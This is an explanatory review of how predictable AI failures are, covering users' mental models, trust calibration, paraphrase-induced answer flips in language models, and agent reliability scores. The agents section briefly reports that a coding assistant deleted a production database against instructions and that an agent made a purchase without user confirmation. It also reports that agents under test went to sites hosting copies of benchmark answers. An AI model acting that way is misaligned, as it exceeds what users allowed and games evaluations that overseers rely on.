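# Unpredictable AI failures and users' mental models of general-purpose AI

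## Why it matters where a system fails, and not only how often

A general-purpose AI model is a single system that people use for many unrelated tasks. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions. Developers usually summarize such a model's performance by its accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. A user can learn from the accuracy how often the model fails, but not on which questions, and needs to know both when deciding whether to act on a particular answer. Researchers are increasingly studying whether users can work out where a model fails, and how much users' safety depends on it.

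Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, faced this question before chatbots existed. They met it in cockpits and control rooms, where an operator supervises equipment that does most of the work and has to step in when it goes wrong. The human-factors argument for safe reliance is that an operator who knows a system's limits can compensate for them. For example, an autopilot that cannot handle a certain kind of weather is tolerable if the pilot knows which kind and takes over before it arrives.

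### Mental models and error boundaries

The supervisor needs a mental model, a set of working beliefs about how the system behaves. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter, Norman held that people form such models to understand and anticipate a device, so they have to be able to "run" the model in their heads. But the models Norman found were incomplete and unstable, and people mixed up similar devices. Users of pocket calculators pressed the clear key several times, even on machines that did not need clearing, because one rule for every calculator saved them from remembering which machines needed it. This habit wastes a few key presses on a calculator, but a simple rule like "this thing is usually right" could do more harm.

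The older literature on mental models was mostly about users' understanding of how a system works. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report on what software users know, describes a mental model as knowledge of a system's parts and how they produce its behaviour. A narrower set of beliefs, about when the system will be right or wrong, matters most for deciding when to rely on it.

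Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) defined this narrower sense formally in *Beyond Accuracy*. A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. They write it as a function f that takes an input x and the system's output h(x), and returns "true" if the output is correct and "false" otherwise. The user's mental model is a second function, m, which sorts inputs by whether the user trusts the system to get them right. It uses only x′, the features of the input that the user can see. In their running example, a classifier advises a doctor on whether to put a patient in a costly outpatient programme. Suppose the classifier errs only for young patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this overrides the advice for those patients and follows it for the rest. A doctor with a wrong m will accept some bad advice, reject some good advice, or both.

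Two systems can have the same accuracy but fail in very different situations. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that the field should put predictability ahead of performance, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six average 62.5% across roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. One car's success depends almost entirely on the bends, and another's on the fog. Two more depend on a combination of bends and fog, and the last two follow no pattern that a simple formula in those features can capture. A passenger whose car has trouble only with bends can check the map before getting in, but the map wouldn't help a passenger in either of the last two cars.

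A user who knows where a system is likely to fail can practise anticipatory monitoring, which means planning to pay closer attention at those moments or on those tasks. This makes supervision practical, since a user who checks everything with equal care saves little work. When the user doesn't know where to expect failure, graceful degradation helps, because performance declines gradually and visibly as conditions get harder, and the decline warns the user. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) adopts graceful degradation from aviation and car testing as the mark of a robust system, in contrast to one that fails abruptly.

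A system is jagged if its ability is uneven across tasks that look similar or equally hard to people. Its success on a hard question is therefore poor evidence that it will answer a similar but easier one correctly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reported in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that scaling models up had not made them reliable even on easy tasks.

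### Trust that follows reliability

People usually decide whether to use a machine based on trust, and seldom consult an explicit model of its errors. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Lee and See use the existing terms "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

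Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity, and the difference between the first two matters a great deal for AI. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches the automation's capabilities. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and it is poor when a large range of capability produces only a small range of trust. Specificity can be functional, with separate levels of trust for separate functions of a machine, or temporal, with trust changing as circumstances change what the machine can do.

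Suppose an assistant gets 98% of translations and 62% of legal citations right, and a user asks for equal numbers of each. The assistant is right 80% of the time. A user who gives every answer 80% trust therefore trusts the translations too little and the citations too much. Telling this user the assistant's average accuracy would not help, because the user's trust already matches it. When deciding whether to rely on a single answer, the user's trust should match the assistant's reliability on that kind of task.

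The same distinction applies to a system's statements of confidence. Confidence calibration is how closely a system's stated probability of being right matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. One common measure of discrimination is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer had the higher confidence. A system that says it is 80% sure of every answer, and is right 80% of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

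Anyone who uses the term "predictability" therefore needs to specify who or what is predicting. Broadly, it means how well someone can tell in advance which tasks a system will fail. Rabanser and colleagues use it to mean the system's own ability to recognise that it is likely to fail. Either the system or its user may be able to foresee a failure when the other cannot.

### The argument in steps

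A meaning-preserving rewording changes the wording or format of a question and leaves the question and its correct answer the same. When it turns a correct answer into an incorrect one, or the reverse, the change is a flip. The argument about AI models then runs:

1. Harmless rewordings flip some of a model's answers, while its average accuracy hardly changes.
2. Users cannot tell which answers will flip.
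3. Safe reliance on a fallible system depends on being able to tell where it will fail.
4. So a model's average accuracy does not establish that relying on it is safe.

Relying on the model may be safe, but the accuracy figure does not show that it is.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to a model can count flips without recruiting human subjects. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, while accuracy typically moved by five points or less. Testing models cannot show what users can tell, so that premise requires studying people. The human-factors case holds that knowing a system's limits is enough to make reliance safe. The third premise makes the stronger claim that this knowledge is necessary for safe reliance.

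"Cannot tell" is also ambiguous. A user may not foresee an error but still catch it when reading the answer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates anticipative predictions, made before the system runs, from reactive ones, which take the output into account, and notes that deciding is easier after seeing the output. If users reliably spot wrong answers once they have them, the second premise is false in the sense that matters, even if they are bad at predicting errors.

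It is very natural to believe that a machine either knows something or does not. Someone who believes this and has seen one correct answer has no reason to expect a wrong one when the same question is worded differently. Failures caused by rewording are useful examples because they contradict this belief. The argument does not depend on them, though, since an error that persists under every phrasing does the same damage to a user who is unaware of it.

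### Three kinds of unpredictability

Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one a minute later. Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same result when a task is repeated. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of twelve language models as tools for medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed outright on another. Even a user with a perfect mental model of such a system could predict only how likely it is to fail on a given run.

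**Stable results that depend on wording.** When a model's random sampling is turned off, the same wording should produce the same answer, but a different wording may produce a different one. Faghih and colleagues tested models this way so that they could attribute any change in the answer to the wording. To the user, the change still looks random. In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, the user's x′ is roughly the meaning of the question. Two phrasings can share that meaning, so the user sees one input where the model receives two. Bansal and colleagues call this representation mismatch and list it among the causes of a "stochastic" error boundary, which does not cleanly separate successes from errors. If the doctor's classifier is right for one in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure, and the doctor can't see what distinguishes those patients, then any rule the doctor learns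 will sometimes be wrong.

Some failures are stable but follow a rule too long to be useful, even when the user can see every relevant feature. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious if it is simple to represent. "Young patients with low blood pressure" is parsimonious. "Old patients with high blood pressure, or young patients with low" is less so, and a list of four hundred such clauses would be useless to a busy person even if it never changed. Norman's observations of calculator users suggest that people instead adopt a shorter rule that is roughly right.

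A definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* helps to show why these differ in more than name. It measures unpredictability as the smallest expected loss that any predictor can achieve, given a fixed family of predictors and a fixed budget:

Q = min E[S(p̂, v)]

Here v records whether the system succeeded (1) or failed (0), p̂ is the predicted probability of success, and S is a penalty for the gap between them, such as its square. The minimum is taken over the predictors in the family. Suppose a system succeeds on a given task 70% of the time at random. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. More computing power does not reduce this error. If the failures are instead deterministic, whether they depend on wording or on a very long rule, some predictor would reduce the loss to zero, though finding it may be infeasible in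 practice. Such failures are unpredictable relative to the rules a person can remember, but a second program trained on the system's past results might predict many of them.

### What it is worth to know the failures

The payoffs in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues let us calculate the value of knowing where a system fails. Accepting a correct answer gains 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16, and doing the task oneself yields 0.

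In this example, a user gains 4 points by accepting a correct answer, loses 16 by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 for doing the task by hand. A user who accepts everything from a 90% accurate system averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.0 points per task. A user who knows exactly which tasks an 80% accurate system fails, and does those by hand, averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2 points, which is 60% more. To match that, a user who accepts everything would need a system that is 96% accurate.

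In general, with accuracy a, a user who knows the failures earns 4a and one who accepts blindly earns 4a − 16(1 − a). The difference is 16(1 − a), the error rate times the loss. (This holds from 80% accuracy upwards. Below that, blind acceptance loses money, and a sensible user who cannot tell good answers from bad does everything by hand.)

| Accuracy | Accepting everything | Knowing the failures | Value of knowing |
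|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 3.8 | 3.96 | 0.16 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 3.996 | 0.016 |

At 99.9% accuracy, knowing exactly where a system fails is worth 0.016 per task, a hundredth of its value at 90%. This is the strongest reason to think that higher accuracy could solve the problem. Users still couldn't tell where the errors were, but it would hardly matter. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts that unpredictability disappears if a system always gives the best possible result, because the forecast "it will succeed" is never wrong. Rabanser and colleagues write that a system failing in expected ways is preferable to one that fails "rarely but unpredictably". With these payoffs, the predictable 80% system stops being preferable once the unpredictable one is more than 96% accurate.

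Imperfect knowledge of where a system fails helps even less. When the system is 90% accurate, a user who catches 80% of the wrong answers but also rejects 10% of the right ones raises the average from 2.0 to 2.92. At 99.9% accuracy, the same user lowers the average from 3.98 to about 3.59 and would do better to accept every answer.

So far the loss from a mistake has been fixed at 16. If it is 16,000, as for a task where a mistake is ruinous, accepting every answer at 99.9% accuracy brings an expected loss of 16 per task and a gain of only about 4. A user who cannot tell where the errors are should then do every task by hand. Knowing where the system fails is worth 3.996 per task, more than it was worth at 80% accuracy with the smaller loss. Whether greater accuracy solves the problem therefore depends on which tasks people hand over to more accurate systems, and on whether errors become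 rarer faster than they become more damaging.

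## The same question in different words: stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested the argument's first premise, that harmless rewordings flip answers but hardly change accuracy, on 13 language models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini), and nine from the Llama and Qwen families, which anyone can download. The questions came from four benchmarks, or standard test sets: SimpleQA covers obscure facts, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 of harder competition problems.

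GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and each request included a tip, such as reordering the clauses or using a more casual tone. The researchers threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked that the two implied each other. On GSM8K, this left about eight paraphrases per question. Five people read about 1,250 of these pairs, and their judgments agreed with the automatic checks in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

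### Counting the changes

Every answer received a label: correct or incorrect, plus "not attempted" on the two factual benchmarks for replies such as "I don't know". For each question, the label that came up most often across the wordings is the majority label. Faghih and colleagues then computed four figures:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the majority label.
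- The non-determinism rate is the share of questions that received at least two different labels across the wordings.
- Accuracy on any wording is the share of questions the model got right at least once.
- Accuracy on all wordings is the share it got right every time.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, first as written and then in eight paraphrases each.

| Questions | Original wording | Paraphrases |
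|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | all right |
| 5 | right | seven right, one wrong |
| 6 and 7 | right | mostly wrong |
| 8 and 9 | wrong | mostly right |
| 10 | wrong | all wrong |

The model gets seven of the ten questions right in the original wording. It also gets seven right by majority label, because it loses questions 6 and 7 and gains 8 and 9. Its accuracy is 70% both times, but the mismatch rate is 40%. The non-determinism rate is 50% because it also counts question 5. The model gets 90% of the questions right in at least one wording and 40% right in every wording.

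If rewording changes the answers to a share L of all questions from right to wrong and to a share G from wrong to right, accuracy changes by G − L, while the share of answers that flip is G + L. Comparing accuracy before and after rewording shows only G − L, so accuracy can stay the same however many answers flip, as long as L and G are equal.

### What the models did

The rates that Faghih and colleagues published are detailed enough to recover how many questions each model lost and gained.

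| Model and benchmark | Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy (points) | Flipped | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 385 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 11.4% | 23.12% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 129 | 18 | 12 | −4.65 | 23.3% | 23.26% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 1,040 | 45 | 46 | +0.1 | 8.8% | 13.94% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 970 | 17 | 13 | −0.41 | 3.1% | 3.09% |

Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, is the most striking case. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9% both before and after rewording, yet its mismatch rate was 23.12%, or 89 questions. Only 44 of those were flips. On the other 45, the model switched between a wrong answer and no attempt. These switches matter to users because a wrong answer, unlike "I don't know", misleads them, but they don't change the number of right answers. On SimpleQA, the even smaller Qwen-3 0.6B got essentially nothing right in any wording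 and still had a mismatch rate of 9.13%, all from such switches.

Refusals cannot explain the second row of the table. The MATH-500 labels are only correct and incorrect, so all 30 mismatches there were flips.

GPT-4.1 also had 30 flips on GSM8K, but out of 970 questions. Rewording the questions turned 1.9% of its right answers wrong and 22.4% of its wrong answers right. These changes nearly cancel out in the average because the model started with 912 right answers and only 58 wrong ones. On SimpleQA, where it got far fewer questions right, its answers flipped almost three times as often, but its average accuracy changed even less.

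The majority label hides some of the variation a user would meet, since a user normally asks once, in one wording. GPT-4.1's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a TruthfulQA question get different labels about 10% of the time. It answered 76.3% of these questions correctly as written, 85.7% in at least one wording and 58.5% in all of them. So it failed in at least one other wording on nearly a quarter of the questions it got right as written. Having a model paraphrase a question before answering can help because the model gets some questions right only in certain wordings.

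The non-determinism rate reached 47.55%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, but it is less well supported than the mismatch rate. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues give 21% in one table, while their figures in another imply about 30%. The mismatch rates in the table above match the separately published flip rates down to the individual question.

### Larger models and step-by-step reasoning

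The Qwen-3 family allows a fairly clean test of size because its six models range from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The mismatch rate fell from 17.7% in the smallest model to 4.1% in the largest on GSM8K, from 23.3% to 6.2% on MATH-500, and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA. Higher accuracy explains part of this drop, since a model that gets nearly everything right has few doubtful questions left. But right answers also became more stable. On GSM8K, rewording turned 16% of the smallest model's right answers wrong, compared with 3.2% of the largest's.

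SimpleQA is the exception. The smallest model had the lowest mismatch rate there, probably because it declined to answer 90% of the questions. Among the other five models, the rate fell only from 21.8% to 15.0%.

Letting the models reason step by step before answering helped most in mathematics. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it cut the mismatch rate on MATH-500 from 6.2% to 2.1%. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate at four of the six model sizes, including from 15.0% to 20.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Faghih and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves consistency, which is true of the average over their four benchmarks. A plausible explanation for the difference is that working through the steps can correct a calculation but can't supply a fact the model has barely learned.

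### Could something else produce the flips?

The researchers switched off random sampling but did not send identical prompts twice to check that the answers stayed the same. Answers from models that run on a company's servers can vary slightly even at this setting, so some of GPT-4.1's 30 flips on GSM8K may be run-to-run noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared rewordings with exact repeats on a different task, in which language models grade texts. When 19 models graded texts for coherence, their agreement with themselves was 0.18 lower across rewordings of the prompt than across exact repeats. The study also found that random sampling tends to hide the effect of wording, because it already lowers agreement across exact repeats and leaves less room for rewording to lower it further.

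Grading errors alone can produce mismatches. Suppose a grader mislabels 3% of answers at random. The majority label over nine wordings would almost never be affected, but the single label for the original wording would be wrong 3% of the time. A perfectly stable model would then show a mismatch rate of about 3%, the rate GPT-4.1 showed on GSM8K. But grading on GSM8K only compares numbers, so errors there should be rarer. On the factual benchmarks, four language models graded each answer, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both OpenAI models. Grading errors could account for all of Qwen-3 1.7B's flips on TruthfulQA only if the graders had agreed on the wrong label for roughly one in nine of its original answers.

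Flawed paraphrases are a serious worry for GSM8K, where dropping one number makes a problem unsolvable. The human readers agreed with the automatic checks least often on this benchmark, at 92.4%. Average accuracy over all the wordings also fell by 3 to 6.5 points for all 13 models, whether they had started at 63% or at 95%. One would expect a drop this uniform if around one paraphrase in twenty were broken.

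Faghih and colleagues reran the GSM8K analysis, keeping only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. Agreement with the human readers rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate barely changed for the weaker models, with Qwen-3 1.7B going from 11.40% to 10.77%. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98%, and GPT-4.1-mini's roughly halved, from 2.66% to 1.35%. For the strongest models, a third to a half of the measured instability in arithmetic may have come from faulty paraphrases. The factual benchmarks seem less vulnerable to this problem, because human agreement was 97% and 98% and one bad paraphrase seldom changes a majority.

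Models were probably trained on many benchmark questions and might do well only on the exact wording they memorized. That would explain why they lose correct answers when questions are reworded, but not why GPT-4.1 gained 46 correct answers on SimpleQA while losing 45.

### Is sensitivity to wording an artefact of evaluation?

Early reports of prompt sensitivity found large effects on average performance. Sclar, Choi and colleagues found in 2023 that trivial formatting changes that kept the meaning the same could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. An effect that large would be hard to miss in ordinary use, which is one reason to suspect the measurement.

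In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, wording the instructions 12 different ways for each. Under conventional automatic scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a science quiz ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model instead judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The models had mostly been giving right answers in forms that the rigid scoring did not recognize.

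Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related fault in a common way of scoring multiple-choice tests. Rather than having the model write an answer, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each option's text and counts the most probable option as its choice. This favours options in familiar phrasing, such as "speed of movement" over "the rate of the motion". To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two small models on the same documents, but first machine-translated one model's copy into Spanish and back. The models scored 72.3% and 70.0% on a science test. When the researchers scored each option by its most probable paraphrase, the results were 70.4% and 70.3%, so almost all of the gap had come from phrasing.

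These results are good reasons to distrust large swings in average accuracy, but they are much weaker evidence against the flips in individual answers. Faghih and colleagues had the models write free-form answers, which graders judged by meaning or numerical value. Hua and colleagues brought the standard deviation of accuracy down to half a point, but that figure does not reflect gains and losses that cancel out.

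Hua and colleagues' own data contain evidence of instability. To validate their automatic judge, they had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 sets of instructions. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, which the researchers present as a sign of stability. On the other 80 of the 300 questions, changing only the instructions changed whether the answer was right at least once, even with random sampling switched off. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this happened on 48% of the questions. One differing result in 12 is a low threshold for instability, and the test varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. However, scoring artefacts cannot explain the changes, because people graded the answers.

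### Newer models

The newest models Faghih and colleagues tested date from 2025, well behind the leading models of late 2026. Flips were rarer in larger models and, in mathematics, with reasoning, so newer models may well flip less. There is little evidence on individual answers from 2026 models.

In April 2026, Gu and Chen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 350 logic questions, each with four reformulations, for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. It answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. Small error rates add up over five attempts, so the drop is less dramatic than it looks. A model that was right 97.2% of the time on each version, independently, would also get all five right about 86.6% of the time. One common reformulation also reverses the correct answer, so it does not preserve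 the question's meaning.

The type of rewording mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 got both the original and the reworded question right 98.7% of the time when the change was simple, such as a switch to the passive voice, and 93.1% of the time when it was a double negation, such as asking whether it is false that cats are not mammals. It got every version right in only half of the question sets built around stacked negatives. People find such sentences hard too, so a user could anticipate these flips with a simple rule about avoiding stacked negatives.

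The rule depends on the settings. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, the share of stacked-negative sets it got entirely right rose from 50% to 94%. On questions about "all" and "some", the share fell from 92% to 20%, because the model wrongly replied 119 times in 250 questions that the answer could not be determined. The overall figure stayed at exactly 86.6%. A user who had learned where the model failed at one setting would have been badly misled at the other, and could not have detected the change from the overall figure.

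Other recent work mostly reports averages. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the most harmful of three paraphrase styles lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.38 points across six multiple-choice benchmarks. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.66 points. Typing and spacing errors lowered accuracy more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively.

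Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. One comes from some questions being harder than others in every version, and the other from the model answering the same question correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others. If a model answers a share p of a question's versions correctly, that question adds p(1 − p) to the second part. This is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and greatest, at 0.25, when it is right half the time. For some models, the second part made up as much as half of the total. The researchers treat that figure as an upper limit on the effect of wording, because they ran each version only once and could not separate that effect from random variation.

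*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. GPT-5 got some of these paraphrases wrong after answering the original question correctly. Because the model was trained to find such failures, the results don't show how often an ordinary user would write a paraphrase that causes one.

A robustness check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a stable average can establish. The researchers asked nine models to choose what a robot or helper should attend to first: a person or animal in little danger, or an object about to be damaged. In one example, a dog stands happily in shallow water beside a sinking e-book reader. Neither choice is officially right, so the models' answers cannot flip in the strict sense, but they can change. To check whether the results depended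 on the phrasing, the researchers had a model reword the prompts, kept the 262 rewordings that two other models approved, and retested four of the nine models. They found no reliable shift in any of the four.

One of the four, GLM 5.3 Flash, chose the person or animal at least once in four tries on 105 of the original prompts (40.08%) and on the same number of reworded prompts. The percentages would match whether these were the same 105 prompts or two sets with none in common. Li and colleagues published only the totals, which was enough for their purpose, and they caution that other rewordings might have an effect. The margin of error on this figure was about 8.6 points either way, so they could have missed even a moderate shift in the average.

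A prompt-by-prompt comparison would also have to allow for noise. In the main experiment, which used random sampling, GLM 5.3 Flash switched between the two choices on 38% of prompts when given the identical prompt four times.

### Medical images

Models that read medical images show the same pattern, and their contradictions could affect patients. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. Some of these changes may have been from one wrong option to another.

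Yes/no questions remove that ambiguity, because one of two contradictory answers has to be wrong. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 such questions about chest X-rays from hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam, along with 92,856 paraphrases. A model might answer "no" when asked whether there is a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked whether the X-ray shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Across nine models, the flip rate, which measures how often rewording changes the answer, ranged from 3% to 37%. It is not entirely clear whether these are percentages of questions or of paraphrases, because the paper defines the rate per question but labels its main table as per paraphrase.

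A clinician would struggle to guess which kinds of rewording caused flips. Replacing a medical term with a synonym caused flips in only 6% to 8% of cases, while the group of changes that includes rewording "Is there X?" as "Is there any sign of X?" caused flips in 25% to 35%. Sadanandan and Behzadan also used a language model trained on clinical text to measure how far each paraphrase was from the original. Paraphrases that caused flips were slightly further away, but the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.09, far too weak to predict a flip on a particular question.

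A low flip rate can also have a bad cause. A model that says "yes" to everything never contradicts itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank grey images and found that one model, MedGemma-27B, still gave the same answer 85% of the time. Its flip rate on those questions was 9.4%. The smaller MedGemma-4B flipped on 18.2% but kept its answer without the image only 66.4% of the time, so it was apparently using the X-ray more. The researchers see a trade-off between consistency and attention to the image. Their evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because the smaller model flips less in their main results for the same hospital's X-rays. The blank-image test does show that much of the larger model's consistency could come from the question alone.

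## Agents that act: measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until someone acts on it. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking system, and it can act before anyone reads its output. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without its user's confirmation.

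Rabanser and colleagues cite both cases as evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to whether an agent is ready for use. They took four properties from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve scores for them, each from 0 to 1. The properties are consistency; robustness, which is how well performance holds up when the wording, data formats or tools change; predictability, which they use to mean how well the agent recognises its own failures; and safety, which covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

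### How the tests worked

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, still listed the same 15 in late November 2026, so the scores don't cover the leading models of late 2026.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and each has one checkable answer. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer. It can change bookings and issue refunds, and it passes only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

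Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In further runs, the test software made tools fail or changed the format of their data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence in the result from 0 to 100.

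For the final version, the team also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers. One input file had contained the answers, and agents had often gone straight to websites that hosted copies of the benchmark.

### What the consistency score measures

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it uses the same quantity, p(1 − p), that Romanou and colleagues used to measure variation between versions of a question.

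Two agents can both be 60% accurate but differ in reliability. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, it scores 1 for consistency on every task and therefore overall. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Somebody who has watched the first agent handle a request knows whether it will succeed at the same request tomorrow. Watching the second agent can teach them only that it succeeds about 60% of the time.

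An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave a consistency score of 0 to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan announced that version in an essay, *New Paper*. The consistency scores in the essay, 30% to 75%, are not comparable with the corrected ones.

The corrected formula slightly overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. With only five attempts per task, an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task will pass some tasks all five times by luck. Its expected score is 0.04 + 0.96/5, or about 0.23, and even an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2. Princeton chose the formula to describe the observed attempts, not to estimate the underlying chances.

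Scores in Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* range from 0.58 to 0.84. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, which means that two attempts picked at random from its five at the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time. At 0.84, they did so about a tenth of the time.

A high consistency score does not always mean that an agent works well. On GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of attempts right and the most accurate got 79.2% right, but both scored 0.84 for consistency. The less accurate agent was consistent mainly because it nearly always failed.

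Some of the variation may come from changes to web pages rather than from the agents, because GAIA tasks use the live web. The researchers switched off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults, which makes the two kinds of model harder to compare. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. Agents also tended to choose similar types of action on each attempt, but in a different order.

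### What improved between model generations

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Progress on GAIA was uneven between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models released four months apart.

| Score on GAIA | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.73 | 0.91 |
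| Confidence calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Accuracy nearly doubled while consistency barely changed. The comparison is fair because both accuracies are about equally far from 50%, the level that leaves the most room for inconsistency. Princeton summarizes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable than its predecessors on GAIA. That matches the results for consistency and discrimination, but the newer model was much more robust to rewording.

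Reliability improved more on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline's booking system leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. Recent models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

But with only 26 tasks, each one is worth almost four points of accuracy. If an agent always passes or always fails each task, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and repeating the same tasks doesn't shrink it.

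There may also have been fewer repeats than the paper describes. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a τ-bench accuracy of 60.3%, and its *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports 79.5%. Five attempts per task would make 130 in total, which can't produce either percentage. Three per task would make 78, and the percentages match 47 and 62 successes out of 78. With three attempts, the coin-flipping agent would average 0.33 on consistency instead of 0.2, so the smaller number of attempts may explain some of τ-bench's higher consistency scores.

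### Rewordings and broken tools

Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On GAIA it ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. A low score shows that the agent did worse when the wording changed. But an agent can be sensitive to wording and still score high, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others, as they did in the tests by Faghih and colleagues.

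An agent can have a perfect prompt robustness ratio and still give inconsistent results on individual tasks. One agent on GAIA was 34.4% accurate and had a prompt robustness of 1.00, but its outcome consistency was only 0.58. Two attempts at the same task with the same wording had different outcomes about 26% of the time. Its results on individual tasks are unlikely to have been steadier when the wording changed too, so the perfect score means only that its average accuracy did not fall.

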